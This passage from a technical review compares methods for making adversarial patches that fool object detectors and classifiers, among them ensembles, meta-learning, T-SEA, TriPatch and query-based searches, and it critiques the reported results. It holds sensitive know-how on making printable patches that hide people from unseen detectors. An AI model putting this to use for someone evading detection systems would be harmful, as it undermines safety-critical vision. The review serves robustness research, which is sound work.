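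A comparison with AdaEA, an earlier ensemble method, also suggests that the choice of rule may matter less than the results above imply. AdaEA weights each model by how well adversarial examples computed on it fool the others. On YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny, the average score after the attack was 5.0 with AdaEA and 4.6 with Yan and colleagues' rule. The large difference was on Faster R-CNN, one of the surrogates, where the score was 34 with AdaEA and 15 with Yan and colleagues' rule.

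The weighted rule still outperformed the plain sum when the patches were printed. The test used 45-centimetre patches on T-shirts and 355 frames from videos of the wearers. On the three held-out YOLO models, average precision was 34% to 48% with the plain sum and 20% to 35% with the weighted rule.

### Meta-learning

All of these rules minimise losses on models that take part in the optimisation, and they rely on the effect carrying over to others. Meta-learning, or learning from many small tasks how to do well on a new one, can build transfer into the objective. At every step, the program splits the surrogates into a training part $A$ and a test part $B$. It takes a trial step on $A$ alone, $\delta' = \delta - a\nabla L_A(\delta)$, where $a$ is the step size, and then checks how the changed patch does on $B$. The quantity to minimise is

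$$L_A(\delta) + L_B(\delta') \;\approx\; L_A(\delta) + L_B(\delta) - a\,\nabla L_A(\delta)\cdot\nabla L_B(\delta)$$

The approximation holds for small steps. The first two terms on the right are the plain sum. The third rewards patches at which the gradients of the two parts point the same way, the alignment that Demontis and colleagues found to predict transfer. In the two-pixel example, the product of the gradients is −10, so a step that fools the first detector makes the patch worse on the second, and the objective penalises it. The next step uses a different split. Every surrogate eventually appears in both parts, so a fair test of transfer must use a model outside the group.

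Yuan et al. (2021), in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack*, use this idea for whole-image perturbations. They repeatedly sample several classifiers from a larger collection, simulate a white-box attack on some of them and then simulate a black-box attack. Their method borrows only the principle of meta-learning, because it trains no extra model and changes the image directly. They report better transfer than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

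Feng, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Attack*, train an attack model that generates physical adversarial examples. Each training task has a target network, a small support set of images to adapt on and a query set to test the result. After many such tasks, the attack model can adapt to a new network or new images from a few digital and physical pictures, without a long optimisation for each image. Feng and colleagues report better robustness and generalisation than earlier physical attacks on two datasets. This is an easier problem than transfer to a target that the attacker has never tested, because the attack model gets some examples from the new setting. (An unrelated method, also called Meta-Attack, uses meta-learning to estimate gradients from a small number of queries.)

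A researcher could also use the split to train the surrogate's own weights, so that attacks computed on the surrogate work better on other networks. In *Learning to Attack Real-World Models for Person Re-identification via Virtual-Guided Meta-Learning*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) split the data instead of the models. They attack systems that recognise the same person across different cameras, and use computer-generated people for the test part so that the attack does not depend on the quirks of one real dataset.

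Metzen and colleagues use meta-learning to defend against universal patches. Ordinary adversarial training against these patches takes a lot of computation because the best patch changes as the model's weights change during training. Their method, meta adversarial training, learns patches alongside the model so that the patches can adapt quickly to the new weights. Unlike an attacker's patch, which has to work on different models, these patches have to work on successive versions of one model.

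The evidence that meta-learning helps universal patches transfer to unseen detectors is still indirect. Yuan et al. tested faint perturbations, and Feng et al. tested adaptation to new models. A useful experiment would compare a meta-learned patch with one trained on a plain sum over the same surrogates, using detectors that neither patch was trained on.

### More models or more varied ones

*Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization* (Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli, 2024) provides the best evidence on this question, although the researchers tested camouflage for a whole truck rather than a patch. They used rendered images to optimise textures against groups of YOLO models, weighting each model equally, and tested the textures on 12 unseen detectors, including one-stage, two-stage and transformer designs. The table gives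 mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Surrogates | Mean over 12 unseen detectors |
|---|---|
| None (random texture) | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.245 |
| YOLOv8n | 0.212 |
| YOLOv8x and n | 0.164 |
| YOLOv8x, m and n | 0.130 |
| YOLOv5x and n | 0.130 |
| YOLOv5x, m and n | 0.128 |
| YOLOv8m, YOLOv5n and YOLOv3 | 0.098 |
| YOLOv8n, YOLOv5m and YOLOv3 | 0.097 |

The letters give the model's size, from n (nano) to x (extra large). Adding a third YOLOv8 model to a pair helped, but adding a third YOLOv5 model made almost no difference. Among sets of three models, mixing generations lowered the mean by about a quarter. Differences in size matter too. On YOLOv8s, a texture made on the three larger YOLOv8 models (x, l and m) left a score of 0.078, while one made on only the l and n models left 0.047.

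The variety of surrogate models therefore seems to matter more than their number, but these tests cannot separate the effect of variety from the quality of the individual surrogates. The single-model textures in the table come only from YOLOv8. The YOLOv5 pair did better than the YOLOv8 pair, and YOLOv3 appears only in the mixed groups, so the mixed groups may have done better partly because YOLOv5 or YOLOv3 is a better surrogate than YOLOv8.

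The smaller studies provide little evidence that mixing detector designs helps by itself. Tan and colleagues' patch trained on two YOLO models lowered the unseen Faster R-CNN's score by 18.6 points, while their patch trained on YOLOv3 and a different Faster R-CNN lowered it by 17.1. When Zhu and colleagues added SSD as a third surrogate, the mean score over their three detectors fell by only 0.7 points, mostly because SSD's own score fell.

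Dimitriu and colleagues' best texture also worked on transformer detectors, although all its surrogates were convolutional. DINO scored 0.08 with it, compared with 0.72 with the random texture, and RT-DETR scored 0.27, compared with 0.80. The texture affected DINO much more than Winter and colleagues' faint perturbations did, but it covers the whole truck, and the two studies may have used DINO with different backbones. Optimising on several models didn't make up for missing training conditions. The training pictures were all taken in daylight, and at night the best texture's mean rose from 0.10 to 0.26.

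### Memory and time

Each extra surrogate needs its own forward and backward pass on every image, so the time per step grows with the models' combined compute. Dimitriu and colleagues' best texture took about 306,000 such passes (17,000 images, six epochs and three detectors). That is close to the count for one ImageNet-Patch pattern, but the detectors process much larger images, and the program also has to render the truck.

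Memory use need not grow as quickly. A program that adds up all the losses before computing any gradient has to store every model's intermediate results at once. Pintor and colleagues' procedure computes the gradient for one network at a time, so it can discard each network's results before moving on. Weighting rules that use only the current losses can do much the same if they take the weights from the previous step.

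Computing demands still limit published experiments. Tan and colleagues used only two or three surrogates because of limited computing power. Zhu and colleagues found that three gave a slightly stronger patch but chose two because the optimisation needed much less computation. The method used to weight the surrogates can also add a lot of computation. On the same graphics card, Yan and colleagues' method took 434 seconds per pass through the training data and could process four images at once. AdaEA took 1,342 seconds and could process only one, because it repeatedly tests each model's examples on the others.

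## How far can augmentation improve a patch made on one model?

Augmentation can make a patch trained on one well-chosen surrogate transfer about as well as a patch trained on several, at least among detectors of the same generation. With YOLOv2 as the only surrogate, T-SEA lowered the average mAP of seven unseen detectors to 9.16, compared with 36.46 for the older AdvPatch. But nearly three quarters of that improvement came from two small changes to the training settings, and patches trained on poor surrogates still transferred poorly with T-SEA.

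### What T-SEA adds to AdvPatch

To build an ensemble, an attacker has to find several detectors that do the same job. Huang and colleagues designed T-SEA (transfer-based self-ensemble attack) to imitate an ensemble with a single detector. In each step, T-SEA uses the surrogate to find the people in eight training photographs and pastes the patch onto the centre of each person. It then runs the surrogate again and changes the patch to lower the average confidence, with a small penalty that keeps the pattern smooth.

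They first changed two of AdvPatch's training settings, which gave what they call the enhanced baseline. One is the patch scale, the ratio of the patch's length to that of the person's box, which they reduced from 0.2 to 0.15 during training. They argue that a suitable scale makes the optimisation learn larger patterns, which survive when the patch shrinks to fit a distant person. (The caption of their own plot credits a larger training scale with the improvement, which contradicts the text.)

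The other setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the patch. AdvPatch cuts it when progress stalls, and Huang and colleagues noticed that a temporary stall could shrink the rate so much that the optimisation never finished. Their new rule multiplies the rate by a decay factor when

$$\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}<\varepsilon_1 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}}{\ell_t}<\varepsilon_2$$

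Here $\ell_t$ is the mean loss in pass $t$ through the training photographs, and both thresholds are 0.0001. As printed, the conditions also hold whenever the loss falls, so the rule would cut the rate in every pass that makes progress. The conditions presumably refer to the size of the change.

T-SEA then adds three kinds of random variation, which the paper calls self-ensemble strategies. The first flips, crops, resizes and rotates the photographs and shifts their colours, keeping the changes mild so that the pictures still look natural.

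The second, ShakeDrop, varies the surrogate. Many networks contain residual blocks, which compute a correction $F(z)$ to their input $z$ and normally output $z+F(z)$. ShakeDrop changes the output to

$$z_{\text{out}} = z + (\beta+\alpha-\beta\alpha)\,F(z)$$

The program draws $\beta$ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 2. When $\beta$ is 1, the bracket equals 1 and the block works normally. When $\beta$ is 0, the bracket equals $\alpha$, which can remove the correction or double it. For an input of 3 and a correction of 2, the normal output is 5, but with $\beta=0$, $\alpha=0.4$ gives 3.8 and $\alpha=1.7$ gives 6.4. The average factor is 1, so the network still behaves roughly as it did in training.

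When computing the gradient, the program replaces $\beta$ with a second, independent coin toss. Half the time the two tosses differ, and the gradient is then computed for a slightly different network than the one that produced the scores. ShakeDrop needs residual blocks, and Huang and colleagues note that it cannot be applied directly to transformers. YOLOv2's standard backbone has no residual blocks, and the paper does not explain what ShakeDrop does on this surrogate, even though the paper's best result came from it.

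The third variation hides part of the patch. With a probability of 0.9, the program covers a randomly placed square of the patch with mid-grey before pasting the patch. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's, so it hides up to 16% of the pattern. This keeps the attack from relying too heavily on any one area.

T-SEA trains a patch with up to 1,000 passes through 614 photographs, or about 614,000 image passes, twice as many as Dimitriu and colleagues used to make their truck texture on three detectors. T-SEA therefore uses less memory and avoids the search for extra models, but it doesn't necessarily need less computation.

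### A good surrogate matters as much as the method

Huang and colleagues made a patch on each of eight detectors and tested it on the other seven. The table gives mAP on INRIA, where every detector scores 100 without a patch. In the paper's controls, a plain grey patch lowers the average mAP of each group of seven to between 73 and 76.

| Surrogate | AdvPatch, seven unseen detectors | T-SEA, seven unseen detectors | T-SEA, surrogate itself |
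|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.46 | 9.16 | 1.73 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.75 | 10.91 | 3.08 |
| YOLOv4 | 36.17 | 14.18 | 4.22 |
| SSD | 51.61 | 19.29 | 5.13 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.25 | 19.59 | 1.37 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.19 | 40.28 | 5.76 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 55.90 | 42.35 | 4.11 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.83 | 47.93 | 0.51 |

T-SEA improved transfer from every surrogate, by 14 to 32 points. But the three surrogates that transferred worst with AdvPatch also transferred worst with T-SEA, and their T-SEA patches transferred less well than the plain AdvPatch made on Faster R-CNN. The patch made on YOLOv3-tiny was the strongest on its own surrogate and the weakest on other detectors.

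The Faster R-CNN patch left the six YOLO models at 4 to 14, which is further evidence against Wu and colleagues' claim that Faster R-CNN patches work poorly on YOLO.

A patch trained on one good surrogate can also compete with one trained on an ensemble. T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch reduced average mAP on YOLOv3-tiny, YOLOv4 and YOLOv4-tiny to 5.3, while Yan and colleagues' weighted ensemble of three detectors reduced it to 4.6. The comparison slightly favours the ensemble because the two studies used different protocols, and even a grey patch lowered mAP further in Yan and colleagues' tests (to an average of 65, against 78 in T-SEA's).

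### Where the improvement comes from

For YOLOv2, Huang and colleagues report scores for the enhanced baseline alone, so the effect of the new training settings can be separated from that of the three random variations. The last column, calculated for this report, shows the share of the total improvement that came from the new settings.

| Target | AdvPatch | Enhanced baseline | T-SEA | Share from new settings |
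|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of seven unseen detectors | 36.46 | 16.59 | 9.16 | 73% |
| YOLOv5 | 43.38 | 9.77 | 6.91 | 92% |
| SSD | 41.28 | 23.82 | 20.55 | 84% |
| YOLOv4 | 48.49 | 18.58 | 5.68 | 70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 39.27 | 29.73 | 16.38 | 42% |

The older AdvPatch was evidently far from fully optimised, and much of T-SEA's advantage comes from optimising the patch more fully. The random variations matter most on Faster R-CNN, the only two-stage detector, where they account for more than half of the improvement. That fits the idea that they reduce overfitting to the surrogate, although SSD, which also differs from YOLOv2 in design, gained little from them. The shares also depend on the order in which the changes are added, so the variations might have accounted for more of the improvement if Huang and colleagues had first tested them with the old settings.

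The paper's main ablation, a test that adds the parts of a method separately, uses YOLOv5 as the surrogate. The table gives its results.

| Version | mAP on YOLOv5 (surrogate) | Mean mAP on unseen detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Enhanced baseline, as labelled | 13.39 | 48.25 |
| With varied photographs | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| With ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| With masking of the patch | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| With all three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

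The first row has exactly the same scores as AdvPatch, but the enhanced baseline and AdvPatch differ by 20 points on YOLOv2, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

If the first row really shows AdvPatch, the 28.7-point improvement from that row to the last includes the effect of the new settings, so the ablation overstates the effect of the random variations. If the new settings accounted for 73% of the improvement, as on YOLOv2, the variations contributed only about 8 points. If instead the row is labelled correctly and the AdvPatch figures elsewhere come from the enhanced baseline, the ablation is sound, but T-SEA's lead over the real AdvPatch on YOLOv5 is unknown.

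The ranking of the three variations is more reliable, provided that they all started from the same version. Masking the patch helped most, both on the surrogate and on unseen detectors. Varying the photographs helped least and was the only variation that weakened the patch on its surrogate. The ablation never removes one variation from the full method, so it can't show whether masking alone, with the new settings, would work nearly as well as the full method.

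The abstract of Huang and colleagues' CVPR 2023 paper, like that of the 2022 preprint, describes the training changes as "slightly adjusting" the older strategy. This understates the changes, given the YOLOv2 results. The public code of Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) includes ready-made patches. Its change log lists fixes to the training and evaluation scripts four days after release, but no revised scores. Running that code on YOLOv5 with only the two new settings would resolve the question.

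The measured improvement also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the patch. Huang and colleagues repeated the YOLOv5 test with five optimisers. AdvPatch left the unseen detectors at 55.97 with the worst optimiser and 32.93 with the best, while T-SEA stayed between 15.43 and 19.59. Their main comparison uses Adam, the second-worst optimiser for AdvPatch, which gives T-SEA a lead of 29 points. With BIM, the best optimiser for AdvPatch, the lead is 14 points. The best T-SEA patch still beats the best AdvPatch patch by 17.5 points, a smaller lead than in the main comparison.

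### Independent tests of T-SEA

Independent tests show a smaller advantage, and some show none. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared defences against T-SEA and 12 other attacks. It tested patches on the detectors they were made on, so its results don't directly measure transfer. Without a defence, average precision for people was 36.57 under T-SEA and 33.89 under AdvPatch, so AdvPatch, the older attack, was slightly stronger.

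The single-detector results in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* also differ greatly from the original ones. T-SEA left YOLOv3 at 32.20 and Faster R-CNN at 43.67, compared with 5.76 and 3.08 in the original paper. The choice of images probably explains part of the gap. According to the supplement, the researchers drew 1,000 images at random from 288 INRIA and 2,693 COCO images, so about nine in ten should come from COCO if each image was equally likely to be chosen. In the original study, T-SEA's patch lost much of its strength on COCO.

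T-SEA's patches were also fairly easy to remove in the benchmark. NAPGuard, a defence that uses a detector trained to find patches, raised average precision from 36.57 to 79.21. It did less well against patches that imitate a natural picture, such as a dog, though those patches were much weaker even without the defence. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who know which defence is in use can get past many of them, so the 79.21 figure applies only to an attacker who did not plan for NAPGuard.

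The best independent evidence on transfer itself is the retest on eight datasets in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. About half of T-SEA's effect beyond random noise carried over from YOLOv2 to Faster R-CNN when measured by mAP, and almost none by the stricter measure. The paper notes that patches trained only on low-resolution photographs such as INRIA's usually do poorly on high-resolution driving scenes. T-SEA's random crops and colour shifts can't supply detail that the training photographs lack.

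*AdvSerial* tested T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch on three newer YOLO models and found that it hid almost nobody. ShakeDrop produces variants of the surrogate that all keep its basic design and learned weights, so it is not surprising that they don't substitute for a detector from several generations later.

Other researchers have used T-SEA as a standard attack without testing its transfer. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) used it with seven optimisation methods on Faster R-CNN to compare backbones trained with and without labels.

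### TriPatch

T-SEA varies the training conditions but has a simple aim, which is to lower the detector's confidence. TriPatch, the method in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, combines some augmentation with a broader aim. It adds up three losses. The first is the average confidence of the boxes labelled "person". The second is the overlap between predicted and true boxes, weighted by confidence, so that lowering it moves boxes off the person. The third concerns non-maximum suppression:

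$$L_{\text{nms}}=\frac{1}{|P_K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_K}\log\!\big(1+e^{\,\mathrm{IoU}(B_i,B_j)-\tau}\big)\,c_i\,c_j$$

$P_K$ contains all pairs among the $K$ most confident boxes. $B_i$ and $c_i$ are a box and its confidence, and $\tau$, typically 0.5, is the overlap above which suppression deletes the weaker box. Another term keeps the colours printable, and training varies brightness, noise, rotation, size and perspective.

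The third loss probably works mostly by lowering the boxes' confidence. For two boxes with an overlap of 0.9, halving both confidences cuts the penalty by three quarters, while removing the overlap entirely cuts it by about half. The paper's explanation is that the loss makes confident boxes suppress each other, but lowering the loss reduces their overlap, so suppression would delete fewer of them. Suppression also always keeps the highest-scoring box, so it could not hide a person by itself.

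The researchers made patches on eight detectors, from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9 and Faster R-CNN, and tested each patch on all eight. Over the 56 pairings of different detectors, mAP averaged 16.4 on INRIA and 10.5 on COCO. (These averages are not in the paper.) The paper says its attacks were generally more effective on INRIA, but its scores show the opposite. The results therefore don't conflict with those of Bayer and colleagues, whose patches also lowered mAP more on COCO.

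The direction of transfer is harder to establish, because the table's labels and the text disagree about which axis shows the surrogate. On INRIA, for example, the scores for YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN are 1.15 in one direction and 44.25 in the other. The text's version seems more likely, because by the table's labels, a patch made on YOLOv2 would reduce YOLOv4 to 0.08, while YOLOv4's own patch would leave it at 18.87.

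This matters for any comparison with T-SEA. Six detectors appear in both studies, and over the 30 pairings of a surrogate with a different target, the average mAP on INRIA is 15.7 for TriPatch and 22.3 for T-SEA. But attackers can choose their surrogate. T-SEA's YOLOv2 patch left the other five shared detectors at an average mAP of 7.2. TriPatch's best surrogate left them at 0.4 by the table's labels and 11.1 by the text, so whether it clearly beats T-SEA here depends on which is correct. The TriPatch study also has no control patch, and its patches may cover more of each person.

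The paper directly compares the two methods only on the detectors each patch was made on. The next table compares its T-SEA scores with those Huang and colleagues published. All scores are mAP on INRIA, and both papers set the score without a patch to 100.

| Detector | T-SEA, original paper | T-SEA, TriPatch paper | TriPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.76 | 14.17 | 11.98 |
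| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.51 | 4.28 | 2.15 |
| YOLOv4 | 4.22 | 23.08 | 18.87 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.37 | 8.76 | 6.19 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08 | 31.16 | 28.40 |

TriPatch beats the T-SEA scores reported in its own paper on all six detectors, but it beats the originally published T-SEA scores only on YOLOv2. The TriPatch paper doesn't explain why its T-SEA scores are so much weaker than the published ones on the other five detectors. Some of its baseline scores appear to come from Huang and colleagues' paper and others from new runs, since its AdvPatch scores match theirs exactly on YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 but not on YOLOv3-tiny or Faster R-CNN.

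The TriPatch paper reports similar results from four random starting points for its optimisation, a check that the T-SEA paper lacks. In the TriPatch ablation, removing any of the three losses weakened the patch. But the ablation used only YOLOv5 and did not test the patch without augmentation, so it can't show which parts of TriPatch help a patch transfer.

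## Can a patch be found by querying a model whose internals are hidden?

An attacker can find a universal patch by querying the model if it returns scores and the attacker can submit a very large number of images. In the best-documented test, patches found this way made a VGG network return the attacker's chosen class on about 72% of patched photographs, compared with at most 3% for patches transferred from another network. But each patch required about three million queries, and the same method reached only 30% on a ResNet.

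### Searching without gradients

A query shows only how well one patch worked on one image, not how each pixel should change, so an attacker without gradients has to try many patches and compare the results.

The simplest way is random search, which makes a random change to the patch, submits the patched images to the model and keeps the change only if the loss falls. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) start from a square filled with 1,000 randomly placed blocks of saturated colour. At each step their variant, Patch-RS, repaints one random block. The blocks shrink as the search goes on, and the last steps change one colour channel of one pixel.

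Zeroth-order methods use queries to estimate the gradient. The program adds small random changes $\epsilon_i$ to the patch $\delta$, reads the loss $L$ for each altered patch and averages:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\delta+\sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of trial patches and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. Suppose the patch is a single number, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and trials with $\epsilon=1$ and $\epsilon=-1$ give losses of 0.50 and 0.54. The estimate is (0.50 − 0.54)/(2 × 0.1) = −0.2, so raising the number lowers the loss. A 50 × 50 pixel colour patch has 7,500 numbers, and each trial measures the slope in only one random direction, so the estimate is noisy unless $n$ is large.

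Other methods search a smaller space. *PatchAttack* (2020) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards. The agent picks a texture from a prepared library, cuts out a piece and chooses where to paste it. According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, the reward in a targeted attack is the logarithm of the target model's score for the desired class. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) searches the input of a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce realistic pictures. The GAN generates each candidate patch from a list of 120 numbers, which the attack improves with zeroth-order estimates.

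All of these methods need scores, because they depend on seeing small improvements. When a service returns only the top label, most small changes to a patch leave the answer the same, so they don't guide the search. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this by giving score-based attacks only the label. With patches covering 24% of the picture and 50,000 queries per image, Patch-RS produced its target class on 0.1% of images on a ResNet. With full scores, Croce and colleagues' Patch-RS had reached 55.6% on a ResNet with a patch covering 3%. The method from *PatchAttack* still reached 82% with labels alone, presumably because its textures already resemble the target class.

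Chen and colleagues' own method, DevoPatch, needs only the model's predicted labels. It pastes a photograph of the target class over most of the picture, then shrinks and moves the rectangle as long as the attack still succeeds. The search covers only four integers, the coordinates of two corners. DevoPatch succeeded on every image after about 1,300 queries, but starting with most of a real photograph of the target class nearly guarantees success. The size of the final rectangle is more informative, averaging 24% of the picture for targeted attacks and 10% for untargeted ones.

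These rectangles also transferred to networks of a different design, where they produced the target class on 10% to 20% of images. Patches optimised with gradients in the same positions did so on at most 0.2%. A photograph of a real object that fills a quarter of the picture probably influences any classifier, so this result is weak evidence about whether adversarial patterns transfer. DevoPatch also fits each rectangle to one image.

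### Sparse-RS for universal patches

In the most useful test for universal patches, Croce and colleagues searched for a 50-pixel patch for each of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. At each of the 100,000 steps, the program pasted the candidate patch into 30 training photographs at random positions and added up the losses. It drew new photographs and positions every 10,000 steps so that the patch would not come to depend on a particular batch.

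They then pasted each finished patch into 500 other photographs, at 100 random positions in each, and counted how often the network returned the target class. The table gives the percentages, averaged over the ten classes.

| Method | VGG | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from the other network, PGD | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Transfer from the other network, MI-FGSM | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Estimated gradients, PGD | 35.1 | 15.5 |
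| Estimated gradients, ZO-AdaMM | 45.8 | 6.0 |
| Sparse-RS with SignHunter updates | 63.9 | 13.8 |
| Sparse-RS with Square Attack updates | 72.9 | 29.6 |
| Patch-RS | 70.8 | 30.4 |
| White-box PGD | 99.6 | 94.9 |

PGD, MI-FGSM and ZO-AdaMM are rules for using gradients to update the patch. SignHunter and Square Attack are existing query attacks that Croce and colleagues used within their framework. The two best searches are effectively tied, since results varied by a few points between the three runs.

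Querying clearly beat transfer here, but the transfer baseline was weak because Croce and colleagues made each transferred patch on a single surrogate, and ResNet and VGG are quite different networks. In Kumar and Agarwal's test, Pintor and colleagues' patches, which are the same size but come from three surrogates, seem to have made a VGG predict the target class on about 12% of photographs. Querying would still beat that rate by a wide margin.

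Success rates also vary widely between classes. Patch-RS patches for "digital clock" worked in 97% of trials on VGG and 92.5% on ResNet. Those for "colobus", a kind of monkey, worked in 80% of trials on VGG but never on ResNet. Without the digital clock, the ResNet average falls from 30% to 23.5%. A search of this length may therefore fail for an attacker who needs a particular label, while one who can accept any of several labels can pick an easy one.

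The main text gives a budget of 100,000 queries for a universal patch, but according to the appendix, every step runs the classifier on all 30 photographs, which makes three million images per patch. Fitting a patch to a single image takes far fewer queries. For targeted 40-pixel patches on VGG, Patch-RS needed 22,912 queries per image on average and succeeded on 72.7% of images, close to the universal rate. By that measure, the universal search is worthwhile only if the attacker wants to alter more than about 130 pictures or cannot know the picture in advance.

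### Searching against object detectors

Lapid and colleagues used the idea to hide people in the INRIA photographs from five detectors. They lowered the product of each detector's objectness and its probability for "person", adding terms to the loss to keep the patch smooth and make it look like a recognisable class. The next table gives average precision for people. Its last column gives the result for the better of two attacks with full access to the detector.

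| Detector | No patch | Best other query attack | Patch of Invisibility | Better white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 41.6 | 23.2 | 8.4 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 47.1 | 16.3 | 11.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 25.6 |
| SSD | 72.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 82.2 | 57.3 | 85.9 |

The method beat the best of its query-based rivals by 18.4 to 30.8 points. Lapid and colleagues report the best of eight settings for each detector, which makes the method look better, but even the worst setting beat all of these rivals on all five detectors. They also claim to beat the white-box attacks on YOLOv5s and SSD, but in both cases they compare their patch with the weaker of the two white-box attacks, and the stronger one did slightly better than their patch. Their patch beat both only on L-DETR, a transformer detector on which the white-box attacks hardly worked.

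Searching the GAN's input seems to account for much of the gain. A similar evolutionary search over pixels left Tiny-YOLOv3 at 78 or higher. But a random search of the GAN's input left it at 68, so the search method also matters.

Lapid and colleagues then tested each detector's best patch on the others. Each row shows one patch, and lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Patch made on | Tiny-YOLOv3 | Tiny-YOLOv4 | YOLOv5s | SSD | L-DETR |
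|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 23.2 | 50.9 | 36.0 | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 31.4 | 16.3 | 36.4 | 51.9 | 80.2 |
| YOLOv5s | 41.2 | 57.7 | 28.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 |
| SSD | 48.7 | 50.1 | 46.3 | 37.2 | 76.7 |
| L-DETR | 45.6 | 44.1 | 45.8 | 56.0 | 57.3 |

A patch found by queries therefore depends on the model it was made on, much as a patch made with gradients does. Lapid and colleagues say the L-DETR patch was the most successful on Tiny-YOLOv3, YOLOv5s and SSD, but in the table a patch from a tiny YOLO model did better on all three. Sparse-RS patches made on YOLOv5s also transferred better than theirs to two models, leaving Tiny-YOLOv3 at 33.9 compared with 41.2 in the table, and Tiny-YOLOv4 at 41.4 compared with 57.7.

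The study has no grey patch as a control, but the patches from the pixel-based random search can stand in for one because they barely worked, lowering the detectors' scores by only 5 to 20 points. Against this control, the Tiny-YOLOv3 patch has a transfer ratio of about 0.71 on YOLOv5s, 0.48 on Tiny-YOLOv4, 0.46 on SSD and 0.19 on L-DETR. Comparisons between rows are less reliable. The pixel-based patches left YOLOv5s at about 75 when made on a YOLO model and 85 when made on SSD or L-DETR, so something other than the surrogate probably differed between those tests.

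### BB-Patch

*BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) claims the strongest transfer of any query-based patch. It adapts ZO-AdaMM to find untargeted universal patches and reports that a patch made on one ImageNet classifier works about equally well on others. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy in per cent.

| Patch made on | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 68.02 | 64.06 | 68.20 |
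| ResNet-50 | 34.21 | 34.22 | 34.21 |
| VGG16 | 35.88 | 35.88 | 35.21 |
| MobileNet | 35.92 | 35.88 | 35.92 |

Accuracy falls to between 34% and 36% on every model tested. Kumar and colleagues conclude that their patch does not depend on the model's architecture. A simpler explanation is that the patch hides so much of the picture that any classifier fails. The study cannot rule this out, because they do not give the patch's size and ran no control with a grey or noise patch. They also do not give the number of queries.

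Covering the picture doesn't fully explain the numbers, though. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021), a defence against patches, relies on the observation that classifiers usually still label a clean picture correctly when a mask hides part of it. So a plain square would have to be large to halve accuracy. Even a very large one should not bring three networks with different starting scores to within 0.01 points of each other, a difference of one photograph in 10,000. An error in the evaluation or in the table seems more likely.

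As printed, BB-Patch's algorithm compares the loss on the patched picture with the loss on the clean one, so the difference mostly measures the effect of the whole patch, not of the small change being tried. Croce and colleagues' test of ZO-AdaMM, the same optimiser, gave 45.8% on one network and 6.0% on another, as uneven as one would expect. BB-Patch shouldn't count as evidence about transfer until someone repeats the test with a control.

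### Recent searches that fit one image

The newest work mostly makes attacks on a single picture more efficient. *PatchBandit*, from *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, learns which positions in the picture look promising, estimates gradients for the patch's pixels and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls. An attack counts as successful if the score of the picture's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or lower. By that measure, it succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS.

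The query counts in *PatchBandit* conflict. The median for YOLOv5 is 1,079 in one table and 49 in another, and for Faster R-CNN it is 177 and 8. Each larger number is about 22 times the smaller one, so the smaller numbers probably count search rounds of about 22 queries each. The paper uses the 49 to claim over a thousand times fewer queries than *Patch of Invisibility*. That comparison would be misleading even if 49 were right, because *PatchBandit* starts a new search for every picture.

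The researchers also printed one patch and put it on a bottle. On the original bottle, YOLOv5 reported a chair from the front and a television at a slight angle. On two new bottles, it still reported a bottle, with scores of 0.41 and 0.81, but placed the boxes badly. Neither result on the new bottles would meet the paper's criterion for success, so the pilot is weak evidence of transfer to new objects.

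Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Out-of-the-box*, attack detectors that return only the position and label of each box. Their tool finds a small set of pixels sufficient to cause a detection and changes them. They report results comparable to or better than those of other black-box methods, but the changes are faint and made to individual pictures. *ColorFD* (2026) attacks detectors for aerial and satellite images with several small squares of plain colour. Each square needs only one colour rather than thousands of pixel values, which makes it easier to print and to optimise when gradients must be estimated from queries.

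### What the queries would cost

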